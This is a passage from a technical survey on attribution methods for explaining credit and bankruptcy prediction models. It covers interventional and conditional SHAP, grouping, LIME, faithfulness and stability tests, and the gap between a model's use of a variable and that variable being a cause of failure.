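|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.8, −0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Interventional attributions depend on the model's formula, including parts that do not affect its predictions for any real firm. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that conditional attributions are the same for any two models that agree on all real cases. Conditional attributions therefore cannot show which ratio the model uses.

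### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional treatment on causal grounds. They distinguish a firm's real leverage from the number entered into the model. The entered numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relationships in the economy. An analyst should therefore measure the effect of one input by setting its value and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged. On this view the conditional 0.2 for x₂ is wrong, because changing x₂ never changes the output. They warn researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

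Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) set out to make that improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They argue that ignoring dependence between variables can produce very wrong explanations. They extended KernelSHAP with several ways of estimating the missing values, such as assuming a normal distribution or giving more weight to training cases that resemble the applicant. In a simulation with ten variables, their best version had an average error of 0.20, compared with 1.18 for both ordinary KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP.

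Aas and colleagues measured error against the exact conditional values, so a method that estimates interventional values was bound to do badly. The result shows that their estimator works, but it doesn't establish that conditional values are the right ones to estimate.

Their mortgage lending example shows how much the choice can matter. They trained an XGBoost model (AUC 0.88) to predict default from 28 variables summarising customers' daily balances and transactions, and sorted the variables into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the PD most under the conditional treatment lowered it most under ordinary KernelSHAP.

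Frye and colleagues offer better evidence against using impossible inputs, because their task had an independently known answer. They simulated cases with 20 variables that normally move together, and made outliers by reversing the first five. A model detected the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five variables the largest attributions. Interventional attributions failed to do so for a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional attributions failed far less often. The interventional calculation mixes values from different cases, which breaks the usual correlations and creates new outliers. A default model isn't designed to detect broken correlations, so the error rates for credit are probably lower.

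In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For a refused applicant, they prefer interventional values because these reflect how the lender's model works. They fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's variables by attribution, and set the top ones to their averages one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

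That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a variable's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the variable moves to the average. Still, the test shows the practical drawback of conditional values, which can point an applicant to a variable that the model ignores.

Chen and colleagues prefer conditional values for scientific discovery. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated variables and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. Interventional values did about as well when the lasso was replaced with a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. That regression took seconds to fit, while estimating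 the conditional values took six hours.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also favours interventional values for loan applicants, although it notes that they require predictions for unrealistic cases. It proposes a decomposition that combines interventional and conditional values. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a catch-22. For explaining a refusal, however, the problem with conditional values is more serious, because they can give weight to a variable that played no part in the decision, even when the lender computes them perfectly. With interventional values, a lender can reduce the number of impossible applicants by choosing references carefully and grouping variables.

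### Proxies for protected traits

The case for conditional values is stronger when a lender wants to check for discrimination. Suppose x₂ in the duplicate example is a protected trait, such as race or sex, that the lender left out of the model. Suppose also that x₁ is a proxy, a permitted variable that closely tracks the trait. The trait's interventional value is 0 and its conditional value is 0.2. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders refused credit by neighbourhood and so, in effect, by race.

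An interventional SHAP value of 0 for a protected trait correctly describes the model's formula, but it doesn't show that the model treats groups equally. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the model uses only x₁ and the protected trait equals x₁². The trait's interventional value is 0 even though x₁ determines the trait. A zero therefore cannot prove demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group.

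Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The interventional SHAP value for sex fell to zero, but the adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its conditional SHAP values were also similar to the original's.

Conditional values have the opposite weakness. If a model uses income but not sex, and men earn more than women, sex still gets a non-zero value, whether or not income is a legitimate predictor of default. The value also doesn't show which variable is the proxy. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index got some of the credit in a mortality model that never used it, and that adding it to the list of variables lowered the relative importance of the others. They note that checking correlations is another way to find proxies. A lender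 that knows applicants' protected traits can also compare PDs and approval rates between groups without using attribution.

### Grouping and Owen values

Grouping treats correlated variables as one. It switches all members of a group together from the reference's values to the applicant's, so it never combines one firm's x₁ with another firm's x₂. In the duplicate example, the pair gets 0.4 for all three models under both treatments.

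Nair and colleagues tested grouping correlated variables on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, using a neural network with monotonic constraints and ten variables. One refused applicant had a probability of default of 86%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. Three overlapping measures of past-due accounts had attributions of 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98, and credit age had 1.57. When the past-due measures were grouped, their attribution was 4.48, compared with 1.79 for credit age. Without grouping, a list of the top four reasons would have included much the same problem three times.

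The group's value is 4.48, while its members' individual values sum to 4.54 before rounding differences. The value for credit age also changed. Both differences arise because grouping variables changes the players in the Shapley game. Aas and colleagues instead compute a conditional value for each variable and then add the values within each cluster. The two procedures generally give different totals.

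Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, keep a separate value for each variable in a group. They average each variable's contributions only over orders in which the members of each group enter one after another. Each group's total then equals the value it would get as a single variable.

Suppose a lender refuses only people who have high utilisation, a high total balance and a short history, and compares them with someone who has none of these. Whichever variable enters last causes the refusal, and each is last equally often, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If utilisation and balance form a group, only the four orders that keep them together remain. History comes last in two of them and each of the others in one, so the Owen values are 1/2 for history and 1/4 each for utilisation and balance. The grouping alone moves history from a tie to first place, so the lender should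 fix its groups before it sees the explanations. Aas and colleagues recommend forming them once, from the correlations in the data, because groups that differed between applicants would make explanations hard to compare.

A group total also hides the contributions of individual variables. For the model 2x₁ − x₂, the total of 0.4 hides the −0.4 for x₂, which would alert a validator that the model treats one measure of debt as a sign of safety. In Sudjianto and Burakov's study, a large attribution for revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, which a refused applicant would want to know. Grouping a proxy for a protected trait with ordinary credit variables could also hide the proxy's contribution. Grouping still allows implausible combinations of values from different groups.

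### Conditional weight of evidence

Sudjianto and Burakov also propose a measure that needs no reference applicant. Unlike a scorecard's weight of evidence, which is the same for everyone in a band, their conditional weight of evidence measures what a characteristic adds once the rest of the applicant's file is known:

W = log-odds of default given the whole file − log-odds of default given the file without that characteristic

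Suppose the default rate is 10% among people who share the rest of the applicant's file, whatever their revolving credit figures, and 20% among those who share those figures too. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the evidence from the figures is log(2.25), or 0.81. A negative value would mean that the figures lowered the odds.

The lender can estimate the second term by training another model without the characteristic. Sudjianto and Burakov got better results by training a model on the remaining variables to predict the full model's PDs instead of actual defaults. In the simulation, where they could calculate the true values, the typical error was 0.09 to 0.18 with this method and 0.15 to 0.21 with models trained on actual defaults. The method is accurate enough for revolving credit, whose true values had a standard deviation of 0.51, but not for instalment debt,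 whose standard deviation was 0.10. It also needs an accurate full model, which they had.

The new estimates improved most on ordinary weight of evidence for file age, whose effect was designed to reverse depending on utilisation. Where the true evidence from file age was substantial, the ordinary measure had the right sign in only 28% of cases, compared with 99% for the new estimates.

Overlapping variables also affect this measure. It gives zero to each of two identical delinquency flags, as drop-and-retrain importance does. Averaging over all orders of adding the variables, as Shapley values do, splits the evidence equally between the flags, but a variable can then get credit just for being correlated with others. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of instalment debt from their formula for default, its evidence given the rest of the file fell to exactly zero, but its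 order-averaged evidence among refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116.

They also applied the measure to 9,443 credit files from a public FICO dataset on home equity credit lines. The number and mix of accounts had an average information value of 0.24 alone but only 0.04 given the other variables, so the other variables already contained most of its information about default. The true values are unknown for these borrowers, so nobody can check the individual estimates.

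The evidence can also look stronger when the comparison includes only borrowers the lender previously approved. Among refused applicants in the simulation, this raised the evidence from revolving credit by an average of 0.54 and from delinquency by 0.74. Sudjianto and Burakov do not offer the measure as a reason for refusal, because it describes what a characteristic reveals about default, while a reason must explain the applicant's score.

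## How accurate and stable explanations of credit models are

A lender that explains a refusal with SHAP has no record of the true explanation to compare it with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, and they look at three different properties:

- Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. To test it, change the variables that the explanation lists and see whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies.
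- Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when something unimportant changes. To test it, retrain the model with another random seed or on another sample of borrowers, then explain the same applicants again.
- Agreement is the degree to which different methods give the same explanation. To test it, run two methods on one model and count how many of their top variables match.

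An explanation can be stable, or match the output of another method, without being accurate. A method that gave credit utilisation as the main reason for every applicant would be perfectly stable but often wrong, and two methods with the same flaw can agree on a wrong explanation. An accurate explanation can also be unstable, because it has to change when retraining changes the model.

### Why faithfulness tests can contradict each other

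The refused applicant in the small credit model has all three risk factors and log-odds of 0.5, above the lender's cut-off of −1.39. One explanation might list utilisation and history, while another lists delinquency and utilisation.

Two common tests compare such lists. The sufficiency test keeps the listed variables at the applicant's values and sets the others to those of a reference, here someone with no risk factors. The comprehensiveness test sets the listed variables to the reference values and keeps the others at the applicant's values.

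| Variables listed | Log-odds when only these are kept | Log-odds when only these are reset |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation and history | −1.0 (refuse) | −1.5 (approve) |
| Delinquency and utilisation | −1.5 (approve) | −3.0 (approve) |

Utilisation and history score better on sufficiency, because keeping only those two leaves the log-odds closer to the original 0.5 and is enough for a refusal. Delinquency and utilisation score better on comprehensiveness, because resetting them lowers the log-odds further. The ranking reverses because utilisation and history interact. Their joint effect of 2 requires both features, so resetting either one removes it.

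Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three published tests. The third test is infidelity, which compares each attribution with the change in the score when that variable changes, and averages the squared errors. In their example, a case with four factors scores 20 and a reference with none of them scores 0. Three explanations give these results:

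| Attributions for factors 1 to 4 | Top two factors | Infidelity | Score with only the top two kept | Score with the top two reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three tests. The attributions 12, 3, 2, 1 perfectly predict the effect of changing any single factor, but keeping only their top two factors preserves just 1 of the 20 points. The model behaves reasonably, since adding a factor never lowers its score. If the model added up its factors, the true effects would score best on all three tests.

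Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests check different claims that an explanation could be making. A list of variables can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and a set of attributions can also be a forecast of what happens when each variable changes. A faithful explanation must make a true claim, but which claim it makes depends on how it is used. They work through the case of US denial notices. A lender choosing a tool will therefore find a high faithfulness score hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

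### LIME and other surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, so that people can read the simple model instead. The best-known version is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues introduced in 2016. It builds a new surrogate for each prediction:

1. Generate many artificial applicants by varying the real applicant's data.
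2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give each artificial applicant a weight that falls with distance from the real one.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear regression, to the weighted predictions, and use its coefficients as the explanation.

The weights in step 3 can decide which variable ranks first. Suppose LIME uses all eight possible applicants in the small credit model to explain the log-odds of the refused one. If all eight count equally, the coefficients are 1.5 for delinquency and 1 each for utilisation and history. If each difference from the refused applicant divides the weight by nine, the coefficients for utilisation and history rise to 1.8 each and delinquency drops to last place. The more the weights favour applicants similar to the refused one, the more the surrogate reflects that changing utilisation alone would remove the whole joint effect.

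LIME usually draws its artificial applicants at random, so running it twice on the same applicant and model can give different answers. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two indices to measure this and applies them to credit risk. *Explanations of Machine Learning predictions* (2020) reports satisfactory results on a default model with 100 variables, where repeated runs changed the size of the effects only slightly. But it concludes that LIME is unreliable for models of large datasets with correlated variables, which include most credit models.

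### Nine tools and 3,000 refused applicants

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough public test of these tools on consumer credit. FinRegLab and Stanford researchers ran the test together, and they knew of no other independent public evaluation of commercial tools under lending rules.

The data came from one of the three big US credit bureaus and covered people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether each person would become severely delinquent on a card, have a card debt written off or go bankrupt within 24 months. About 15% of those with a known outcome did. The sample had roughly 650,000 observations, split about equally between training and testing, and 652 variables.

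The researchers trained four models. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 of the 652 variables and had AUCs of 0.820 and 0.802. XGBoost and a larger neural network used all 652 and had AUCs of 0.871 and 0.860. All four were off-the-shelf models and hadn't gone through the rounds of revision that a lender's model would.

Seven companies took part in the wider study: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. For 3,000 applicants to whom XGBoost gave a PD above 10%, which the study treated as refused, five of the companies listed the four variables most responsible. The researchers added four open-source versions, for a total of nine tools:

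- Four used SHAP and chose the largest positive values, meaning the variables that raised the applicant's PD most.
- Two used SHAP but ignored the sign, so they could also choose variables that lowered the PD.
- Three used LIME.

Blattner and colleagues tested faithfulness in two ways. In the neighbour test, they found real applicants who closely matched the refused applicant on the four listed variables and checked whether the model would approve them. If it approved many, something outside the list must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they moved the four variables in a favourable direction and recorded how far the PD fell. They ran both tests on four randomly chosen variables as a benchmark.

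| Tool | Matching applicants approved | Change in PD, percentage points | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *XGBoost and larger neural network* | | | |
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Random variables | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| *Logistic regression* | | | |
| SHAP, largest positive values | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Random variables | 27% | +1 | 2% |

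On the complex models, the four SHAP tools that used the largest positive values clearly passed, beating the random variables every time. Changing the variables they chose also lowered the probability of default (PD) more than changing the variables most correlated with those. LIME beat the random variables in only about half of the perturbation tests, and changing the variables it chose slightly raised the PD on average.

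The two SHAP tools that ignored the sign did worse on the neighbour test, with 15% to 24% of matching applicants approved. Ignoring the sign is a mistake in using SHAP rather than a flaw in its values, because a variable that lowered someone's PD can't explain a refusal. At least one company offering such tools did ignore it, so a lender can't assume that a product based on SHAP will do as well as the best ones here.

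For logistic regression, SHAP did better on the neighbour test but LIME did better on the perturbation test, a real-world case of the reversal that Shanklin and colleagues describe. LIME's linear approximation suits logistic regression, which is linear in log-odds. The SHAP tools also varied widely on this model. Changing the variables chosen by one tool lowered the probability of default by 17 points, while changing those chosen by another lowered it by only 1 point.

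The neighbour test can also mislead, because people who match on four variables tend to match on everything correlated with them. If a model used only one of two duplicate leverage ratios, a tool that listed the other would pass the neighbour test, even though changing that ratio would not affect the prediction. The perturbation test would catch this error, so the case for SHAP on complex models depends on its passing both tests.

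Even the best tools explained only part of each refusal. On the complex models, changing the four variables that the best tool identified reversed only 15% of refusals and lowered the probability of default (PD) by an average of about a sixth of its standard deviation among refused applicants. Changing four variables has little effect when a model spreads its weight over hundreds. Reversals were also limited because the sample included applicants far above the cut-off and the researchers kept every variable within the range in the data.

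Four of the companies also supplied their own models, with AUCs of 0.844 to 0.871. Results for five of these models were better on one measure, as changing the four variables lowered PD by 6 to 10 points and reversed 11% to 38% of refusals. The order of the variables was less informative, since in three of the five models the top two variables had a larger effect than the third and fourth only about half the time.

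These results support SHAP over LIME for identifying the reasons for a complex model's refusals. LIME did well on logistic regression, however, so surrogates do not fail everywhere. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the same project, concludes that no tool performed best across all the regulatory tasks it examined. Those tasks also included finding the causes of racial disparities and tracking how a model's behaviour changes over time.

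### Artificial loans with a known answer

Blattner and colleagues could compare tools only with one another and with benchmarks, because nobody knows the true reasons for a real refusal. Alonso and Carbó (2022), of Spain's central bank, avoided this problem in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* by generating artificial loan data in which they set each variable's importance. They trained XGBoost and deep neural networks to predict default on these data, ranked the variables by SHAP and by permutation importance, and measured how close each ranking came to the true one.

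Alonso and Carbó found that SHAP was more accurate than permutation importance, especially for XGBoost, but the accuracy of both varied considerably with the dataset and the model. Their artificial variables had low correlations, so the study doesn't test the methods on strongly correlated variables, which cause the most trouble on real credit files. They suggest that lenders could group correlated variables before explaining a model, which would make real data more like the data in the study.

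Their test also combines errors in the explanation with errors in the model. It compares explanations with each variable's known importance in the data, but an explanation is supposed to describe the model. If XGBoost fails to learn that a variable matters, even a perfectly faithful explanation will rank it too low and score worse. Alonso and Carbó therefore tuned their models carefully and examined how predictive accuracy affected the results. They tested rankings for the whole population, so the study can't establish how often SHAP correctly identifies the reasons for an individual applicant's prediction.

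### How much the tools agree

Agreement between the nine tools depended heavily on the model. Two SHAP tools that both picked the four variables with the largest positive values had an average of 2.4 variables in common per applicant on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Two LIME tools had an average of 1.1 in common on the logistic regression and 0.3 on the complex models.

Even two tools that pass the faithfulness tests can give an applicant lists that differ in half their entries. Blattner and colleagues argue that most of this disagreement is about detail, such as whether a tool lists 30-day or 60-day mortgage delinquency. They tested this by grouping the variables and counting matching groups instead of matching variables. With 14 groups based on the kind of information, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, the overlap between the SHAP tools on complex models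 rose from 1.8 to 2.25. That is close to the 2.4 for logistic regression without grouping, but grouping removed only about a fifth of the disagreement.

With four groups based on the type of loan, the overlap rose to 3.1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two lists of four will often match when there are only four possible entries. The same grouping raised the overlap for the LIME tools from 0.3 to 2.4, yet the variables they listed in the same position had an average correlation of only 0.13, compared with 0.17 for randomly chosen pairs. For the SHAP tools the average was 0.45, so their lists partly reflect the same information.

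### A hundred versions of one model

A lender that retrains its model would like the explanations to stay similar if the predictions do. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested whether this happens on a public dataset of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan from 2005, of which 22% defaulted the following month. They trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different random seeds. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked all 79 variables in each model by total absolute SHAP value.

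They measured stability with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every model ranks the variables in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With m models and n variables,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

S is the sum of the squared differences between each variable's rank total across the models and the average rank total. Lin and Wang obtained a W of 0.9775.

W gives most weight to variables near the top and bottom of the list, so it can be close to 1 even when other variables change rank between models. It would also be about 0.978 if 22 neighbouring variables were in random order in every model and the other 57 kept the same ranks. A lender should therefore look at the ranks of individual variables too.

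The top and bottom of the ranking were stable across the 100 models. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, and a two-month payment delay in September ranked second in 93. The flag for an eight-month delay in April always came last, because only two of the 30,000 customers had such a delay.

Ranks varied most for variables in the middle of the ranking. The six variables that took the most distinct ranks had average ranks between 24th and 37th. One of them, a flag for using revolving credit in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

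Lin and Wang report this pattern without explaining it, but it has two likely causes. Variables in the middle of a long list often have similar SHAP values, so a tiny change can move one past many others. The revolving-credit flag also has close substitutes. About half of the customers used revolving credit in any given month, and many were presumably the same people, so a tree can split on the flag for August, July or September with much the same result. The random seed may then determine which month's flag gets the higher SHAP value. Adding up the SHAP values for all the months would probably give a more stable ranking.

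Changing only the seed is a mild test. A lender normally retrains on newer borrowers, which also changes the data, so the rankings would probably change more. The study also ranks variables across all customers, but one applicant's main reason may be a variable from the unstable middle of that ranking. Lin and Wang did not measure how often individual reasons changed.

Switching to a different type of model had a much larger effect in the study by Blattner and colleagues. They explained the same refused applicants under XGBoost and the larger neural network, each time listing the variables with the largest positive SHAP values. On average, the two lists shared 30% of their variables, although the models' AUCs differed by just 0.011. Neither explanation is necessarily wrong, because the models may have learned different patterns. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, switching between types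 of boosted trees rarely changed the top reason, but these models are similar, and the study grouped related variables.

### Fewer defaulters, noisier explanations

Most loan portfolios have a far lower default rate than the Taiwanese data, which makes the effects a model learns less certain. Suppose that, among a lender's 1,000 borrowers, 20% of defaulters and 10% of non-defaulters had a recent delinquency. A delinquency then adds about 0.81 to the log-odds of default, however many borrowers default. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.19 if 500 borrowers default, but about 0.37 if only 50 do.

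In an additive model, any error in an estimated effect becomes an error in the attribution. Suppose a lender independently estimates two effects whose true values differ by 0.3. The lender would rank them in the wrong order in about 13% of samples with 500 defaulters and about 28% of samples with 50. An explanation faithful to the model would show the same wrong order.

Developers often rebalance their data by duplicating defaulters, generating synthetic ones, or dropping non-defaulters. None of these methods adds information about real defaulters. Lin and Wang decided against rebalancing because adding defaulters might make SHAP values inaccurate and dropping non-defaulters would worsen the model's predictions.

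*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) introduces an index of how stable explanations are and applies it to LIME explanations of tree-based models trained on data without rebalancing. On the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 loans of which 30% are bad, the explanations scored 0.79 for random forests, 0.71 for CatBoost, 0.65 for XGBoost and 0.64 for LightGBM. On a set of telecom customers, they scored between 0.80 and 0.83 for all four models. SHAP explanations scored higher than LIME's throughout.

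The choice of model affected stability much more on the credit data than on the telecom data. But the two datasets differ in many ways besides class balance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rare defaults. A cleaner test would use a single credit dataset and replace defaulters with non-defaulters a few at a time.

### What an attribution cannot establish

Better tools and more data would not solve every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference, and linearity is much the same as Shapley's additivity axiom.

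If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, an attribution method of this kind can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. This result covers common uses of attributions, including describing how the prediction responds to small changes in the inputs, checking whether a model relies on a spurious variable, and advising people how to get a different decision.

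Even when a model has only one variable, a lender can't infer from its attribution alone whether a small cut in that variable would lower or raise an applicant's predicted risk. Let t be the amount by which an applicant's utilisation exceeds the reference. Suppose the log-odds rise by 2t under one model and by 6t − 8t² under another. At t = 0.5, both models give the applicant log-odds 1 higher than the reference, so any complete method, whose attributions sum to this difference, gives utilisation an attribution of 1 in both. But a small cut in utilisation would lower this applicant's predicted risk under the first model and raise it under the second.

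The conclusion depends on how many kinds of model are possible. If the lender knows that the model is a logistic regression, it can recover the coefficient by dividing the attribution by the distance from the reference. If it trained the model with a monotonic constraint on utilisation, it can rule out the second curve. The theorem also shows only that attributions can fail, so it is compatible with the good results for SHAP in the tests by Blattner and colleagues.

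Explanations of simple models can also be inaccurate. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result, that one number per variable cannot represent very simple functions with just one group of correlated variables. It also proves that attributions to groups of variables can represent these functions, which adds a theoretical argument for grouping overlapping credit variables.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether an applicant would be approved with utilisation of 50%, a lender can enter that value and look at the result. For a question this specific, running the model is simpler and more reliable than using SHAP.

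### Good enough for a narrow task

Practitioners can reply that a refusal notice needs only a few variables that contributed to the refusal, not a full description of the model. Blattner and colleagues found tools that can supply these variables. With the best SHAP tools, the complex models would also have refused about 96% of applicants who matched on the four listed variables. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones, so the result doesn't depend on a vendor's proprietary method.

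This is a reasonable defence for that task, as long as the lender runs such tests on its own model. Blattner and colleagues worked with variables whose names the credit bureau had partly masked, so they could not test the next step, where a lender translates variables into the standard phrases on a notice. If the translation is poor, a tool can pass every test described here and still lead to a misleading notice.

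The defence is much weaker when applicants want to know what to change. Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies for changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. On average, the proposed changes would have reversed 80% of refusals by the logistic regression, 36% by XGBoost and 27% by the larger neural network. One tool reached 98% on XGBoost, but it changed an average of 235 variables per applicant. Depending on the model, between a quarter and two-fifths of the proposed changes were also unrealistic, because they were larger than any seen over 12 months in the data.

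The variables that explained a refusal often differed from those the applicant was advised to change. For roughly a quarter to a third of applicants, a company's reasons and its proposed changes had no variable in common. Different companies also rarely gave the same advice. With XGBoost, two companies' proposed changes had nothing in common for 88% of applicants.

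## Importance to a model and causes of failure

A manager whose firm has a high predicted risk of bankruptcy might see debt at the top of its SHAP plot and conclude that paying off debt would save the firm. That conclusion combines three claims:

- Use: the model's prediction depends on the firm's debt.
- Prediction: debt helps to tell which firms will fail.
- Cause: reducing the debt would make this firm less likely to fail.

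SHAP measures how much a model uses each variable to make its predictions. A large SHAP value is evidence that a variable helps predict failure only if the model also predicts well for firms outside its training data, and it is not evidence that the variable causes failure.

A variable can be important to a model without causing failure. Suppose that 10% of firms lose their main customer in a given year. Of these firms, 20% fail, and 80% file their accounts late. Of the other firms, 2% fail, and 10% file late. Within each group, late filers are as likely to fail as firms that file on time. A model whose only input is whether a firm filed late will give late filers a PD of 10.5% and other firms a PD of 2.4%.

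This model uses late filing, which does predict failure. But if a new law made every firm file on time, the same 3.8% of firms would still fail. The model would give every firm a PD of 2.4%, so its predictions would be worse.

### Missing accounts in Italy

Gaps in company accounts may work in much the same way. *Machine Learning for Zombie Hunting* (Bargagli-Stoffi, Incerti and colleagues, 2023) covers 304,906 Italian manufacturers between 2008 and 2017, of which 5.7% went bankrupt, dissolved or entered liquidation. The ratio of earnings to interest payments was missing for 62.5% of the firms. Firms with a missing Z-score in at least one of the previous three years had about 2.5 times the odds of failing.

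The researchers predicted failure one year ahead. Their best model trained only on complete records had an AUC of 0.923, while an XGBoost model that treated missing values as information reached 0.969. The two models were tested on different firms, so the comparison overstates what missing values add if firms with complete records are harder to classify for other reasons. But missing values also ranked near the top when the researchers measured each variable's contribution with Shapley values. Other leading variables included corporate control, net income, taxes, revenue and the number of employees.

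Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues suggest two reasons why gaps in a firm's accounts predict failure. Italian law lets smaller companies file simpler accounts, and managers of struggling firms may prefer to leave out bad figures. A firm that is already winding down might also stop reporting. In any of these cases, filling in the gaps would not save the firm. The researchers warn that their predictors "cannot be interpreted as drivers of failure".

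They also consider what would happen if firms learned that banks were counting missing figures against them. Some firms would disclose their true figures, and missing figures would no longer help predict failure. Others might invent healthy figures, and the model would then miss some failures.

### Do more employees lead to failure?

Other researchers describe their results in more causal terms. In *No more black boxes!*, Carmona, Dwekat and Mardawi trained XGBoost on the accounts of 1,760 small and medium-sized French firms, 175 of which filed for insolvency in 2018. The accounts were from one year earlier. They started with 36 variables and kept the six most important. On the test set, the final model had an AUC of 0.964, identified 29 of 31 failures and wrongly flagged 40 of 303 healthy firms.

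The number of employees was the most important variable, with more than 30% of total importance, followed by the solvency ratio and the current ratio (current assets over short-term debts). In partial dependence plots, predicted risk rose with the number of employees and fell as the other five variables increased. According to the abstract, "a higher number of employees leads to business failure".

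The study supports the claims about use and prediction, at least for this sample, but provides no evidence that hiring people makes firms fail. Ben Jabeur and colleagues found the same pattern in French firms. However, in the XGBoost model that Crosato and colleagues fitted to Italian manufacturers, predicted risk fell at around five employees. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues found that, in their data, firms in the riskiest tenth for three consecutive years had about 17% fewer employees than other firms.

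The definition of failure may explain the French result. The owner of a one-person business in trouble can often close it without filing for insolvency, so firms that do file may be larger than the average small firm even if being larger doesn't make a firm more likely to fail. The way the researchers drew their healthy firms from the database could have a similar effect. A model can predict well within such a sample without measuring the effect of hiring.

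The study's explanation of one failed firm shows how misleading a causal reading could be. The explanation starts from the average prediction of 21.5% and adds the variables one at a time, in a single order, to reach a predicted failure probability of 98.4%. The firm's 24 employees add 23.1 percentage points, more than any other variable, and its low equity per employee adds 13.3.

Suppose the firm dismissed 12 people. Its number of employees would halve and, if its equity stayed the same, its equity per employee would double from 2.72 to 5.44. The model generally associates both changes with lower risk, but the firm would owe just as much as before. It might also have to pay severance and might lose sales. The dismissals could therefore improve the firm's score while making it more likely to fail.

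### Leading variables at different horizons

Rankings also depend on how far ahead the model predicts. *Bankruptcy prediction using machine learning and Shapley additive explanations* (Nguyen, Viviani and Ben Jabeur, 2023) compared several tree ensembles on French firms from different industries, one to five years before failure, and explained XGBoost with SHAP. *Bankruptcy Prediction via Hybrid Resampling and Stacking Ensemble Techniques* (Ampomah, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study used 24 variables and a sample of 4,054 bankrupt and 5,600 surviving firms. XGBoost predicted best across the five horizons, and the leading variables included the tax ratio, the level of interest and debtor days (the time customers take to pay).

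None of these three variables is an obvious cause of failure. Firms that make losses usually owe little tax, but paying more tax would not make them safer. Lenders charge risky firms more, so high interest may partly result from the expected failure, although it also drains the firm's cash.

Slow-paying customers are a more plausible cause. In Gonzalez and Dietsch's bankruptcy model, published in the Banque de France's bulletin, late payments by customers raise a firm's PD by 25%, or by 40% if they are more than a month late. A weak financial structure raises it at least fourfold. Only 8% of failing firms are potentially exposed to late payments. Even if the model's estimates were fully causal, late payments would account for 20% to 29% of failures among exposed firms, or about 2% of all failures. A variable can therefore cause some firms to fail and still explain few failures overall.

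Kwon, Roh and Sohn (2026), in *Advanced machine learning approaches for bankruptcy prediction in the shipping industry*, rank variables separately for three horizons. They used 2,613 yearly records of Korean shipping companies from 2001 to 2023, first with financial variables alone and then with trade, shipping and economic data added. The table shows the best AUC and the top three variables by SHAP in each case. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, and LIBOR is a benchmark interest rate.

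| Years ahead | Records of failing firms | Financial data only | With trade, shipping and economic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | AUC 0.807: current liabilities to sales, EBITDA, interest coverage | AUC 0.851: global trade growth, leverage, company size |
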